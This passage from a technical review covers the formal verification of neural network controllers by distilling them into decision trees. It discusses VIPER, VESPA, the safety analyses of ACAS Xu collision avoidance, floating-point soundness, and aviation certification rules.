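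The rule also applies to agreement between controllers, but there it gives a much weaker bound on failures. Suppose the surrogate matches the network in 20,000 states drawn independently from the network's runs. The disagreement rate is then at most 0.015%, with the same confidence. For runs of 200 steps, Hε is 3%, so even if the surrogate is proved safe, the network could still fail in up to 3% of runs. Running the network 20,000 times without a failure would have bounded its failure rate at 0.015% without a surrogate. Collecting the 20,000 independent states takes about as many runs, because states from the same run are not independent.

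Either bound holds only for the mix of starts and disturbances in the test, and the same restriction applies to more general statistical tools such as conformal prediction and Hoeffding's inequality. Adding random disturbances to the test helps, but it can still miss rare combinations. Suppose someone tests the network from the push example in 100-step runs, each with a random start and one upward push of 0.3 at a random step. The network fails only if the push comes in the first step and the start lies above 0.4. That happens in one run in 1,000, so a batch of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of finding no failures. The rule would then correctly give a bound of 0.3%, but the network would still lack a guarantee like the surrogate's proof, which rules out failure entirely.

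In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) give a real example. They trained a network to steer a simulated airship in randomly varying wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because unlikely winds could make it fail. They report finding the problem only through verification.

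### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the best-documented case of a close copy that turned out to be unsafe. Its designers computed a large table that scores five instructions (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right) in every state on a grid. The state includes the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude, and the previous instruction. A neural network copies this table, which is the reverse of distilling a network into a tree.

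The collision-avoidance table took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce it. The network chose a different instruction in 2.02% of the table's 120 million states. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. Julian and colleagues attribute such improvements to the network's smoother transitions between grid points, but warn that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

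Agreement varies widely between states, which the overall score does not show. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five networks from a widely used early set of 45 with the tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 98.5% of states where it advises no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it advises a turn. Some of this gap may come from a different version of the table, because the one in this paper has nearly 90 million states for each of the five previous instructions. Julian and colleagues reported 90% to 94% agreement on turns for their own network, also below its overall score.

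Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the early set of networks in closed loop. They made the system's task easy by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every instruction, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from collisions. It rounds states to a grid, computes which states one second earlier could have led to a collision under the networks' instructions, and repeats this until it reaches a state where the aircraft are still out of range of each other. They then replayed each candidate path to a collision with the original networks, without rounding.

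They found real collisions within a minute. In one, the drone has already left the path of a much faster aircraft coming from behind, and the networks turn the drone back into it. Without the system, there would have been no collision. Comparing total collisions with and without the system can miss such cases, because the system prevents more collisions than it causes.

Random testing finds these failures only by luck. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. A batch averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when the altitude difference shrank during the encounter, so about 93% of batches of the second type would contain none. For a batch with no collisions, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of two collisions per million encounters. This bound is correct, since the actual rate is about one in 21 million, but it doesn't rule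 out collisions. The backward search found one in which the drone flies at 964 feet per second, while no collision in the random encounters of this type involved a drone faster than 343 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but for a system that rounds the state before passing it to the networks. They note that this does not imply the original system is safe.

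Copying errors may not have caused these collisions. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so it is unclear whether the table would have avoided collisions in the same encounters. Boniol and colleagues checked the table itself against ten properties that earlier researchers had verified on some of the networks, and found that four fail in at least one of the table's five parts. A property proved for a network may therefore be false for the part of the table it copies. The results do not establish this, however, because the earlier proofs covered only some of the 45 networks, and the violations may lie in parts of the table that other networks copy.

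Networks for the related vertical system, which tells pilots to climb or descend, have similar problems. Teuber and colleagues checked whether these networks were safe with intruders in level flight, treating each of eight possible previous instructions as a separate case. They proved two cases safe and found the other six unsafe. In one encounter, the network issues an instruction to climb, then one to descend that leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

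One remedy is to find and correct every disagreement. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for simplified versions of both systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Their networks match at least 97% of the table. They compare network and table at every grid point, store the correct instruction wherever the two differ, and have the system consult this list before it uses the network. The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, and its horizontal version takes up almost 1,000 times less space than the table. The check is exhaustive only because the grid is finite, and it does not cover states between grid points unless the system first rounds each measured state to a grid point.

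## Deploying the verified surrogate instead of the network

The simplest way to get a safety guarantee is to run the surrogate on the machine and use the network only to train it. The proof then covers the controller that is running, so it no longer matters whether the network is safe. The remaining task is to find a surrogate that passes verification and does the job well enough.

The earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) shows how such a proof works for a tree. Suppose the network computes −0.7x, and distillation produced a tree with three leaves:

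- if x is above 0.1, then u = −0.3;
- if x is below −0.1, then u = 0.3;
- otherwise u = 0.

The action is fixed within each leaf, so the next state is a simple formula. For states between 0.1 and 0.5, the next state is 1.2x − 0.3, which lies between −0.18 and 0.3, and the leaf for negative states is the mirror image. For states in the middle leaf, the next state is 1.2x, which is within 0.12 of zero. Every state with |x| at most 0.5 therefore moves to within 0.3 of zero in one step, so the states with |x| at most 0.5 form an invariant set and the tree is safe for all time.

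The tree performs worse than the network but is no less safe. The network would bring x to zero, while the tree only keeps x within about 0.18 of zero, because its middle leaf applies no control.

### How VIPER distils a tree

VIPER, the 2018 method of Bastani and colleagues, is still the usual starting point. It needs to know how much a mistake in each state would cost. Let Q(x, a) be the total reward that the network can expect if it takes action a in state x and then acts as usual. The weight of a state is

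w(x) = Q(x, N(x)) − min Q(x, a),

where the minimum runs over all actions a. It is the loss from taking the worst possible action once. If pushing left is worth 190 points and pushing right is worth 20, the weight is 170. If the two are worth 190 and 189, the weight is 1, and a tree that gets this state wrong loses almost nothing. Some training methods produce a network that outputs action probabilities and no Q. VIPER then uses the logarithm of each probability in its place.

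In each round, VIPER runs the current tree and, like DAgger, labels each state the tree visits with the action the network would take there. It then samples a training set from all the labeled states collected so far, with probability proportional to w(x). It fits a new tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one threshold test at a time. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation.

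For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds with 10 runs each. The resulting 769-node tree won every point, as the network had. The same procedure without the weights (plain DAgger) needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score. For a score of 20 out of 21, the tree had 127 nodes with the weights and 3,459 without them.

Later results cast some doubt on how general this saving is. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, distilled trees for Pong with and without the weights and found that trees of the same size scored about the same. They suggest several possible reasons, including that their trees could compare two inputs and that they limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited the depth. The weights can also be wrong if the network estimates Q poorly.

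### Proving that a tree never loses at Pong

Bastani and colleagues had no model of the physics in the Atari version, so they could not prove anything about whole games. They wrote a toy version in which a ball bounces on a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the controller moves a paddle along the bottom. Five numbers describe the state, two each for the ball's position and velocity and one for the paddle's position. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

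The proof uses a variant of the invariant set. The ball starts in the upper half of the screen, and the proof must show that it always returns there within 40 steps. This bound assumes that the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a trip down and back up takes at most 2 × 20 steps. Each return puts the ball in a permitted starting state again, so the same argument applies to the next trip, and the tree never loses.

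To check the claim, they combined the tree with the physics. Within one leaf the paddle's movement is fixed, and between bounces the ball moves in a straight line. The state space therefore splits into a finite number of regions, each with one linear formula for the next state. They wrote down these formulas for 40 consecutive steps and used Z3, a program that solves systems of logical and arithmetic constraints, to search for a start in the upper half from which the ball does not return in time. If Z3 proves that the constraints have no solution, no such start exists anywhere in the continuous range.

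Although the 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, Z3 found a violation, the oscillating paddle near the edge of the screen described earlier. One repair was the extra node that makes the tree take a safer action in that region. The other made the paddle one unit longer and left the tree unchanged. The proof succeeded after either repair, and each check took just under five seconds.

### What a ten-step proof misses

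A decision tree with one threshold test earned a perfect reward on the cart-pole task, which was to move the cart to the right without dropping the pole. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first 10 steps of a 200-step run, and only under a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues chose the short horizon because they had no invariant set for this system. The approximation is good while the pole is nearly upright, but they did not bound its error, so the proof does not strictly apply to the original system.

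König and colleagues later showed that a tree verified for 10 steps can still fail after step 10. They used VIPER to distil 21 new trees for the standard balancing task and verified them over 200 steps, but none passed. For 20 of the trees, simulation also found real failures among 100 million sampled starts, so those results were not false alarms. One tree had near-maximal reward and passed verification for 10 steps, but 12 of the 100 million starts led to a failure. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure in that tree.

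Bastani and colleagues also proved a stability result, which has no time limit. A controller is stable if the state approaches a target from every start in some region around it. The usual way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function, a formula that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere in the region, and decreasing along every trajectory. The trees distilled from the network were not stable, so the researchers instead distilled a controller computed from the equations of motion into a three-node tree whose leaves hold linear formulas rather than fixed actions. An optimisation program found a Lyapunov function for this tree in 3.9 seconds, using a polynomial approximation of the physics. The proven region includes every state whose four numbers are each at most 0.03 in absolute value, compared with 0.05 for the starting states in the 10-step proof.

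The Atari Pong results concern robustness, the single-step property used in the earlier timing comparison. For each leaf with a different action, a small linear program computes the distance from the current state to the leaf's box. The smallest of these distances is how far the state can shift before the tree's action could change. At five random states, it ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 units. This check needs no model of the physics, but it does not show that the tree avoids any particular danger.

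### Proofs in continuous time

A physical machine keeps moving between the controller's decisions. A drone can leave its permitted corridor just after one decision and return before the next, and a proof that covers only the moments of decision does not rule this out. In 2023, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues published the first method that covers the time between decisions, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*.

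For each control cycle, the method computes two reachable sets, one enclosing all states the machine passes through while the action stays fixed and the other enclosing all states it can be in at the end of the cycle. It then cuts the second set along the tree's splits, much as König and colleagues do, and continues with each piece. When every set at the start of a cycle lies inside sets it has already covered, no new states can appear, and the result holds for all time.

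Schilling and colleagues distilled trees from networks for four systems and verified all of them on a laptop. Their paper gives two different times for each, and the table lists both.

| System | Nodes in the tree | What they proved | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 177 | It stays in its corridor and reaches the end within 30 control cycles | 84 s or 6.5 min |
| Cart and pole | 5 | The pole stays within its angle limit for all time | 15 s or 40 s |
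| Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) | 7 and 9 (two trees) | The free end swings up to the target height | about 100 s and 112 s |
| Mountain car | 9 | The car reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 s or 16 s |

Other researchers had already verified the quadrotor's original network. They had to split the starting states into 16 parts, and each part took between 10 and 59 minutes to verify, for a total of at least 160 minutes. Even the longer verification time for the tree is 25 times shorter than that, though the comparison is rough because the two groups used different tools.

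The number of sets can grow exponentially. If a tree has three leaves and every set touches all of them in every cycle, 25 cycles produce 3^25 sets, or more than 800 billion. In practice most sets lie within a single leaf, and Schilling and colleagues found that the difficulty depends mainly on how often a set straddles a threshold, not on the size of the tree. They also proved that no algorithm can decide safety over unlimited time for every tree, even with the simplest possible physics. A method can still succeed on particular trees, as theirs did for the cart and pole, but it failed in a first attempt at a harder version in which the cart must swing the pole up from hanging down.

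### Unlimited time for tree ensembles

A single small tree is often too crude, so many machine-learning applications use an ensemble, in which several trees each score every action and the controller takes the action with the highest total. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) presented the first verification method built for such controllers, and it covers runs of any length.

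Predicate abstraction groups states that have the same answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, so there are finitely many groups even if there are infinitely many states. For each pair of groups, a solver determines whether the controller can move the machine from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no chain of such moves leads from a starting group to an unsafe group, the controller is safe forever. For the three-leaf tree above, the single question "Is |x| at most 1?" is enough. The tree moves the state from x = 1 to 0.9, and no other state in the group gets farther from zero, so the state can never leave the group.

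A chain that reaches an unsafe group may be a false alarm, because one move may end in a different state from the one where the next move starts, even though both states are in the same group. If so, the method adds questions that split the groups more finely and tries again, until it finds a proof or a real failure.

Jain and colleagues distilled networks into ensembles of 5 to 30 trees for two classic planning problems (stacking blocks and delivering packages), an Airbus logistics problem and a small wheeled robot. Most of the ensembles reproduced their network's behaviour almost perfectly, though some in the Airbus problem did not. With one exception, verification was faster for the ensembles than for the networks, often by orders of magnitude. Some ensembles passed within seconds, while verification of the corresponding networks hit the 12-hour limit.

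The method requires linear formulas for how the state changes. The robot's sensors do not follow such formulas, so Jain and colleagues used a looser model that allows every real outcome and some impossible ones. A proof for this model also holds for the simulated robot, but a failure found in the model may be one the robot cannot have.

### Repairing a tree with failed proofs

When verification fails, an engineer could train another tree and hope that it passes. VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, instead uses the failure as training material. It repeats three steps:

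1. Compute the tree's reachable set, step by step, until part of it is unsafe or the time limit is reached.
2. Trace the unsafe part back through the actions that led there, to find a region from which the tree goes on to fail.
3. Continue training the tree by reinforcement learning, with half of the practice runs starting in such regions and the rest at ordinary starts, and verify the result.

The second step matters because the unsafe states themselves would be useless for practice. Once the pole has fallen, there is nothing left to learn, so VESPA goes back 10 steps for the cart and pole.

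König and colleagues compared VESPA with the same loop using ordinary starts only. On the cart and pole, their trees initially passed verification for an average of 63.8 steps. VESPA raised this to at least 85.1 after two rounds and to 92.7 by the end. The ordinary loop took ten rounds to reach 85.1. No tree passed for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. This happened in 40 of the 48 runs, even though the system has only four state variables and the trees are only seven levels deep.

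These figures look weaker than the unlimited proof by Schilling and colleagues, but the two are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, even though the benchmark is the same. Schilling and colleagues verified that a five-node tree keeps the pole's angle within a limit. König and colleagues used much larger trees and also required the cart to stay on its track.

VESPA did better on the mountain car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It had to reach the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. At first, the trees provably did this from an average of 55.7% of the starting range. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 runs had produced a fully proven tree, compared with 46 of 60 for the ordinary loop. The 60 runs began from only six different trees, so the advantage may not be typical. Verification took about 23 seconds per attempt, and the proofs account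 for the computer's rounding errors.

A proof that a tree is safe is equally valid whether the tree was the first one tried or the hundredth. By contrast, if someone tests 100 controllers and reports only the best, its test score is probably too high.

### Why fidelity does not matter here

A surrogate that controls the machine needs its own safety proof and an acceptable reward, but it does not need to agree with the network. The three-leaf tree outputs exactly the same action as the network −0.7x only at x = 0 and at about ±0.43, so its exact agreement is practically 0%, yet its safety proof is complete. Fidelity still helps during training, because a tree that copies a good network will usually get a good reward, but the safety proof does not depend on it.

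Schilling and colleagues fitted the quadrotor's tree to only 500 state-action pairs by plain imitation, which does not protect against the growing errors described earlier. But the tree passed verification, so such errors cannot take the quadrotor out of its corridor.

Disagreeing with the network can even make a surrogate safer. One of the robot networks that Jain and colleagues used as a teacher was unsafe because it would drive into a wall. The ensembles they distilled from it were safe because they turn in the last step before the wall, where the network drives forward. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training, and nobody should count on it.

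Farooq and Iqbal could have used this option in their drone study by letting the trees fly the drones. The verified probabilities would then describe the controllers in use, apart from the approximations in the model, and there would be no need to compare the trees with the networks. The drones would probably be slightly less likely to capture all the targets.

### The price in reward and tree size

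On easy tasks, replacing the network does not lower the score. Bastani and colleagues' trees matched the network's perfect score on the cart and pole and in both versions of Pong. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, their tree scored 4,014, about 4% lower than the network's 4,189. That tree had 9,757 nodes, and they did not attempt to verify it.

Since a verifier may need a small tree, comparing rewards at a fixed size is more informative. Vos and Verwer (2023) did this in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, using trees with at most eight leaves on 13 small problems. They distilled trees from a perfect teacher with VIPER, and they also used an optimisation program to search directly for the tree with the highest reward. The table shows six of the problems. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 1 to the best possible policy of any size.

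| Problem | States | Distilled with VIPER | Optimised directly for two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic lights at a crossing | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger hunting an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR (an artificial test problem) | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The frozen lake task, in which the controller has to cross a slippery grid without falling into holes, shows why the large gaps arise. The perfect teacher often passes through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER uses several of its eight leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. The small tree rarely gets that far because it falls into holes on the left, where it has too few leaves. A tree optimised for its own reward uses its leaves for the parts of the grid it visits.

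Direct optimisation did not catch up with VIPER within two hours on tic-tac-toe, the largest problem. It also needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities. Any safety proof needs a model of the system, but a model with continuous states does not provide such a list.

Distilled trees can also be larger than the task requires. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), Topin, Milani and colleagues trained trees directly with ordinary reinforcement learning by treating each threshold test as an extra action. In a simulated production task, their trees earned the same reward as VIPER's with an average depth of about 4 instead of 6. The gap widened as they made the task bigger, because a network with more states to handle learns more needless detail, which VIPER copies. On a simulated road with potholes, where the best reward is 50, VIPER's trees earned 46.3 and the directly trained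 trees earned between 45.4 and 49.2, depending on the learning algorithm.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, adjust a tree's thresholds and actions during reinforcement learning, much as one would train a network. König and colleagues started from trees of this kind, which average about 50 nodes and performed about as well as networks in most of the benchmarks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that the method earned significantly more reward than other ways of learning trees on several tasks, especially a lunar lander and a pendulum. If the plan is to run a tree anyway, it does not have to be copied from a network, and training it directly may be better.

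Repairing a tree to obtain a proof can also lower its reward. On the cart and pole, VESPA's extra training lowered the average score from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues think the score fell because the practice runs ended at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps. The median after the extra training was still 492, so a minority of trees account for most of the drop. On the mountain car, the score rose from 84 to 92.

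Replacing the network with a tree loses the most performance on tasks that need fine coordination. Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into trees of up to 64 nodes. The trees matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games and matched them on two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and a swimmer, but failed to control a walking robot or a hopping one. The good Atari results also depended on tests that compare two inputs, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. With single-input tests, trees of this size performed far worse than the networks. Tests that compare two inputs cut a box of states diagonally, so the pieces are no longer boxes, and the exact cutting that makes single-input trees easy to verify no longer works. An engineer who needs a controller for the walking robot may therefore find no tree that is both good enough to run and simple enough to verify.

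## What an assessor still needs when the surrogate is deployed

Once the surrogate runs the machine, an assessor has to judge a set of if-statements, which assessors have decades of experience with, instead of a neural network. The network becomes a design aid, like a simulation that helped an engineer choose a setting. But the proof also rests on assumptions about the machine, its sensors and its computer, and the assessor needs evidence for each assumption.

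### Reviewing a tree as ordinary software

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace code to requirements, test it against them, and measure how much of the code the tests execute. For the most critical software, the tests must exercise every branch and show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision.

These rules suit a tree well. The 31-node tree for toy Pong has 15 threshold tests and 16 leaves, so 16 test cases, one per leaf, take every branch. Each decision checks only one condition, so the same cases also meet the stricter criterion. Coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because its code is a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero, and a handful of inputs executes all of it, whatever the weights are.

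Full coverage can still miss a wrong threshold. The earlier three-leaf tree, for example, pushes the state by 0.3 toward zero if |x| is above 0.1 and otherwise does nothing. Tests at −0.3, 0 and 0.3 take every branch, but they would also pass if someone had typed 0.2 instead of 0.1. Tests just above and just below each threshold would catch the mistake.

Tracing the code to requirements is harder. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that for learned models "mapping lines of code to requirements is not straightforward", and distillation does not remove this problem. A line of the tree may compare the pole's angle with 0.0731, a number that the fitting algorithm picked and no requirement mentions. One workable answer is to make the safety property the requirement and treat the tree as the detailed design. The proof then shows that the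 design meets the requirement, and the tests show that the code matches the design. DO-333, a supplement to the standard, allows formal proofs as verification evidence.

The assessor then needs to scrutinize the verifier too, since a bug in it could produce a false proof. Invariant sets help because a second program can check the three conditions without repeating the search for the set.

Boniol and colleagues converted the ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees that share identical branches. The resulting C program has about 1.5 million lines, too many for anyone to review, so they compared its output with every entry in the tables. A tree distilled from a network with continuous inputs has no finite reference of this kind, so it matters more that people can read it.

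### The physical model, the sensors and the time horizon

The proof for the three-leaf tree assumes that the state grows by a factor of 1.2 per step before the push. It also holds for any factor from 1 to 1.6, because a state of 0.5 then moves to at most 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.3 = 0.5. Suppose a heavier load raises the factor to 1.65. A state of 0.5 then rises to 0.53, 0.57, 0.63, 0.75 and 0.93, and passes the limit of 1 at the sixth step, although the tree chooses the intended action every time. The model predicts 0.30 after the first step, but the machine is at 0.53, so a monitor that compares predictions with measurements could raise an alarm five steps before the state passes the limit. Before deployment, an assessor would want measurements from the real machine that bound the prediction error over the whole operating range, and a proof that tolerates errors of that size.

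The tree also depends on a sensor for x. If the invariant set is |x| ≤ 0.5, the proof still holds with measurement errors of up to 0.26 at every step. Near the worst case, the true state is about −0.16, the sensor reports just over 0.1, and the tree pushes the state the wrong way, to about −0.49, which is still inside the set.

A sensor stuck at zero is far more dangerous. The tree never pushes, so a system that starts at 0.5 passes the limit after four steps. The controller's log looks normal because doing nothing is the right action at zero. The monitor would also miss the fault, because the model predicts 0 from a reading of 0. Detecting it requires a second sensor or a check for readings that never change.

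A proof that covers a fixed number of steps does not rule out a later failure, and the covered steps may give no warning of one. For example, the cart-and-pole tree passed verification for 10 steps and later dropped the pole. The quadrotor's proof for 30 control cycles is enough if the flight ends within them. Otherwise the assessor has to ask what controls the drone from cycle 31 and whether it is safe from every state the drone may then be in. For a machine that keeps running, the developer can try to show, as the toy Pong proof does, that every run returns to an allowed starting state within the steps the proof covers.

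### From real numbers to running code

Most proofs treat states and actions as real numbers, while computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1.

Researchers have used rounding errors to make verified networks misbehave. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that these errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee, and that someone who can choose a network's weights can exploit the errors to make the verifier CROWN give wrong results. According to the paper, the errors also vary with software and hardware, so a check on one computer may not hold on another.

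*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that an attacker can design a network whose behaviour changes with the computing environment, for instance because the environment affects the order of additions. The change requires no special input, and verifying the theoretical network does not reveal it. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help unless the deployed network uses it too.

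*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives the example of a small piece of a network that computes the smaller of two numbers. It is exact in real arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic it returns 0 instead of ε when given 1 and a tiny ε. The formula (x + y − |x − y|)/2, which also gives the smaller of x and y, shows how this can happen. If ε is small enough, both 1 + ε and 1 − ε round to 1, so the result is 0.

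These examples show that a proof about real numbers may not hold for the program, which rounds. They come from deliberate attacks or constructions, so we can't infer from them how often rounding breaks a proof by accident.

Trees with single-input tests largely avoid the problem, because comparing two stored numbers involves no rounding. Errors can still enter when a program converts the numbers. If the proof uses a 64-bit threshold of 0.1 and the deployed code uses a 32-bit one, the code's threshold is about 0.1000000015. At x = 0.100000001, which lies between the two thresholds, the proof assumes a push of −0.3 but the code applies none.

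In this case the change is harmless, because the proof works for any threshold between 0 and 0.41. In general, the developer can verify both neighbouring actions in a narrow band around each threshold. If the band is at least as wide as the possible rounding and sensor errors, it does not matter which side of the threshold the code ends up on. Alternatively, if the sensor readings and thresholds are whole numbers, the proof and the code can use exactly the same values in integer arithmetic. Trees with linear formulas in their leaves need more care, since they multiply and add.

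The code also has to return each decision on time. On a small embedded board, Boniol and colleagues measured an average of 7.4 microseconds per decision and a maximum of 5,786 microseconds. Both are far below the one-second cycle of ACAS Xu, but a system with a shorter cycle, and a proof that assumes prompt actions, could miss its deadline when a decision takes the maximum time. On a programmable chip, decisions took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds.

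### Aviation rules in late 2026

Europe does not yet have final rules for certifying machine learning in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its expectations in a concept paper. Issue 02, from 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in August, and EASA still listed the issue as proposed in early December.

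EASA is developing binding rules separately. It published a first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, the agency had not yet responded to comments, and that a second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation. EASA expects the new material to "maintain the current level of safety".

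Industry is writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. It also lists an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due in June 2027.

The concept paper distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which runs on the aircraft. Christensen and colleagues explain that objective LM-10 of Issue 02 requires developers to verify the trained model against its requirements, and that objective IMP-11 requires the same for the inference model. Proposed Issue 03 renumbers both objectives but keeps their substance. The draft industry standard's main objective for implementation is similar. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in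 *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, describe it as "semantics preservation of the off-line trained model on the final hardware platform", meaning that the running program must compute what the trained model computes. Export tools can break this equivalence, for example by lowering the precision of some multiplications to suit a particular chip.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes an intermediate document that defines the trained model's behaviour precisely and leaves out everything about training. For a tree, this document could list the thresholds and the leaf actions. The fitted tree would be the trained model, and its C code would be the inference model.

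If the network flies but only the surrogate has a proof, the proof covers neither the deployed model nor its implementation. It could support the objectives only with an additional argument connecting the surrogate to the network. Semantics preservation does not supply that argument, because it relates a model to its own implementation, not to another model that behaves similarly.

It is less clear whether a distilled tree would count as ordinary software. EUROCAE's page says AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. That description does not fit a fixed tree, but the standard's title covers equipment "implemented with Machine Learning", and fitting a tree to data is machine learning. A developer could argue that the proof and the tests make the tree's origin irrelevant, and should find out early whether the authority agrees. Christensen and colleagues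 report that researchers have fitted some learned systems into conventional assurance processes, but only up to level C on a scale where A is the most critical.

### The hybrid design for ACAS Xu

A developer who has a trusted reference can also run a learned copy for part of the state space and the reference for the rest. Damour, De Grancey, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed such a hybrid for ACAS Xu, where the reference is the table and the copy is a set of neural networks:

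1. Divide the state space into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table.
2. For each box, collect the instructions that the table gives at the corners, and check with a verifier that the network can only give one of these anywhere in the box.
3. Store the table's entries for every box that fails the check. In flight, use them whenever the aircraft is in such a box, and use the network everywhere else.

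In about 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same instruction, so a network that passes the check must output that instruction. In the others, it may output any instruction that appears at a corner. An approximate verifier first checked the boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers then took 48 to 63 hours on those it left undecided.

To keep the work manageable, Damour and colleagues covered only encounters at the same altitude and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the drone and 414 for the intruder. This left 304,000 boxes instead of nearly 37 billion. They justify these speeds as the worst case most of the time, because slower aircraft get similar instructions. That justification is weak support for a safety argument, and it doesn't cover faster aircraft, such as the drone in one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

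The hybrid's guarantee is agreement with the table, so it is only as safe as the table. Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement because authorities have recognised its standardisation. They still added simulations comparing the hybrid with the table in operation, to see whether they had verified the right properties.

The box check has an advantage over the later design by Christensen and colleagues, which compares the network with the table only at grid points and rounds every measured state to the nearest one. What counts as agreement at states between grid points depends on how the original system uses the table, and the literature conflicts on this. Christensen and colleagues write that the system interpolates between neighbouring entries, while Boniol and colleagues say it looks up the nearest entry. An assessor would have to settle this before accepting either design.

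The case for including a network at all has also weakened. Boniol and colleagues put the hybrid at 65 MB or more, and Christensen and colleagues put it at 122 MB or more. The exact branching code takes about 12 MB for all five tables, down from 4.7 GB. It does not store the scores behind each instruction, so it cannot yet handle several intruders at once. But for a single intruder it needs neither a network nor a fallback, and an exhaustive test can establish that it matches the table at every grid point.

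### When the simpler controller may be less safe

Even with a proof, a surrogate that is a weaker controller than the neural policy may cause more accidents, because the proof covers only one property under stated assumptions. A tree that provably keeps a drone in its corridor may still drain the battery with clumsy manoeuvres, or cope badly with a gust stronger than the proof covers. A smoother controller can also be better than a coarse one, as *Reluplex* (2017) notes about networks that replace the ACAS Xu table.

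Whether the objection holds in a given case is an empirical question. If the proof is correct, the tree can violate the proved property only when an assumption fails. Suppose the assumptions hold in 99.9% of flights, and that when they fail, the tree crashes in 10% of flights and the network in 4%. The tree then crashes in one flight in 10,000 overall. The network would be safer only if it crashed in fewer than about six of every 100,000 flights in which the assumptions hold. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 50,000 such flights without a crash. The comparison therefore depends mainly on how often the assumptions fail and how the two controllers behave when they do.

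Regulators already compare collision-avoidance systems in a similar way. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares ACAS Xa with its predecessor, TCAS, in simulated encounters that represent about thirty billion flight hours. The encounters come from a statistical model of European air traffic.

An assessor should test both controllers on the same encounters with the same random disturbances, because this makes small differences much easier to detect. Suppose that in a million encounters the network fails 150 times and the tree 160 times. If the two controllers were tested on separate samples, a difference of 10 could easily be due to chance. But if both fail in the same 145 encounters, only the network fails in 5 others and only the tree fails in another 15. Two equally safe controllers would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. Engineers can then replay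 the 15 encounters where only the tree failed to see what went wrong.

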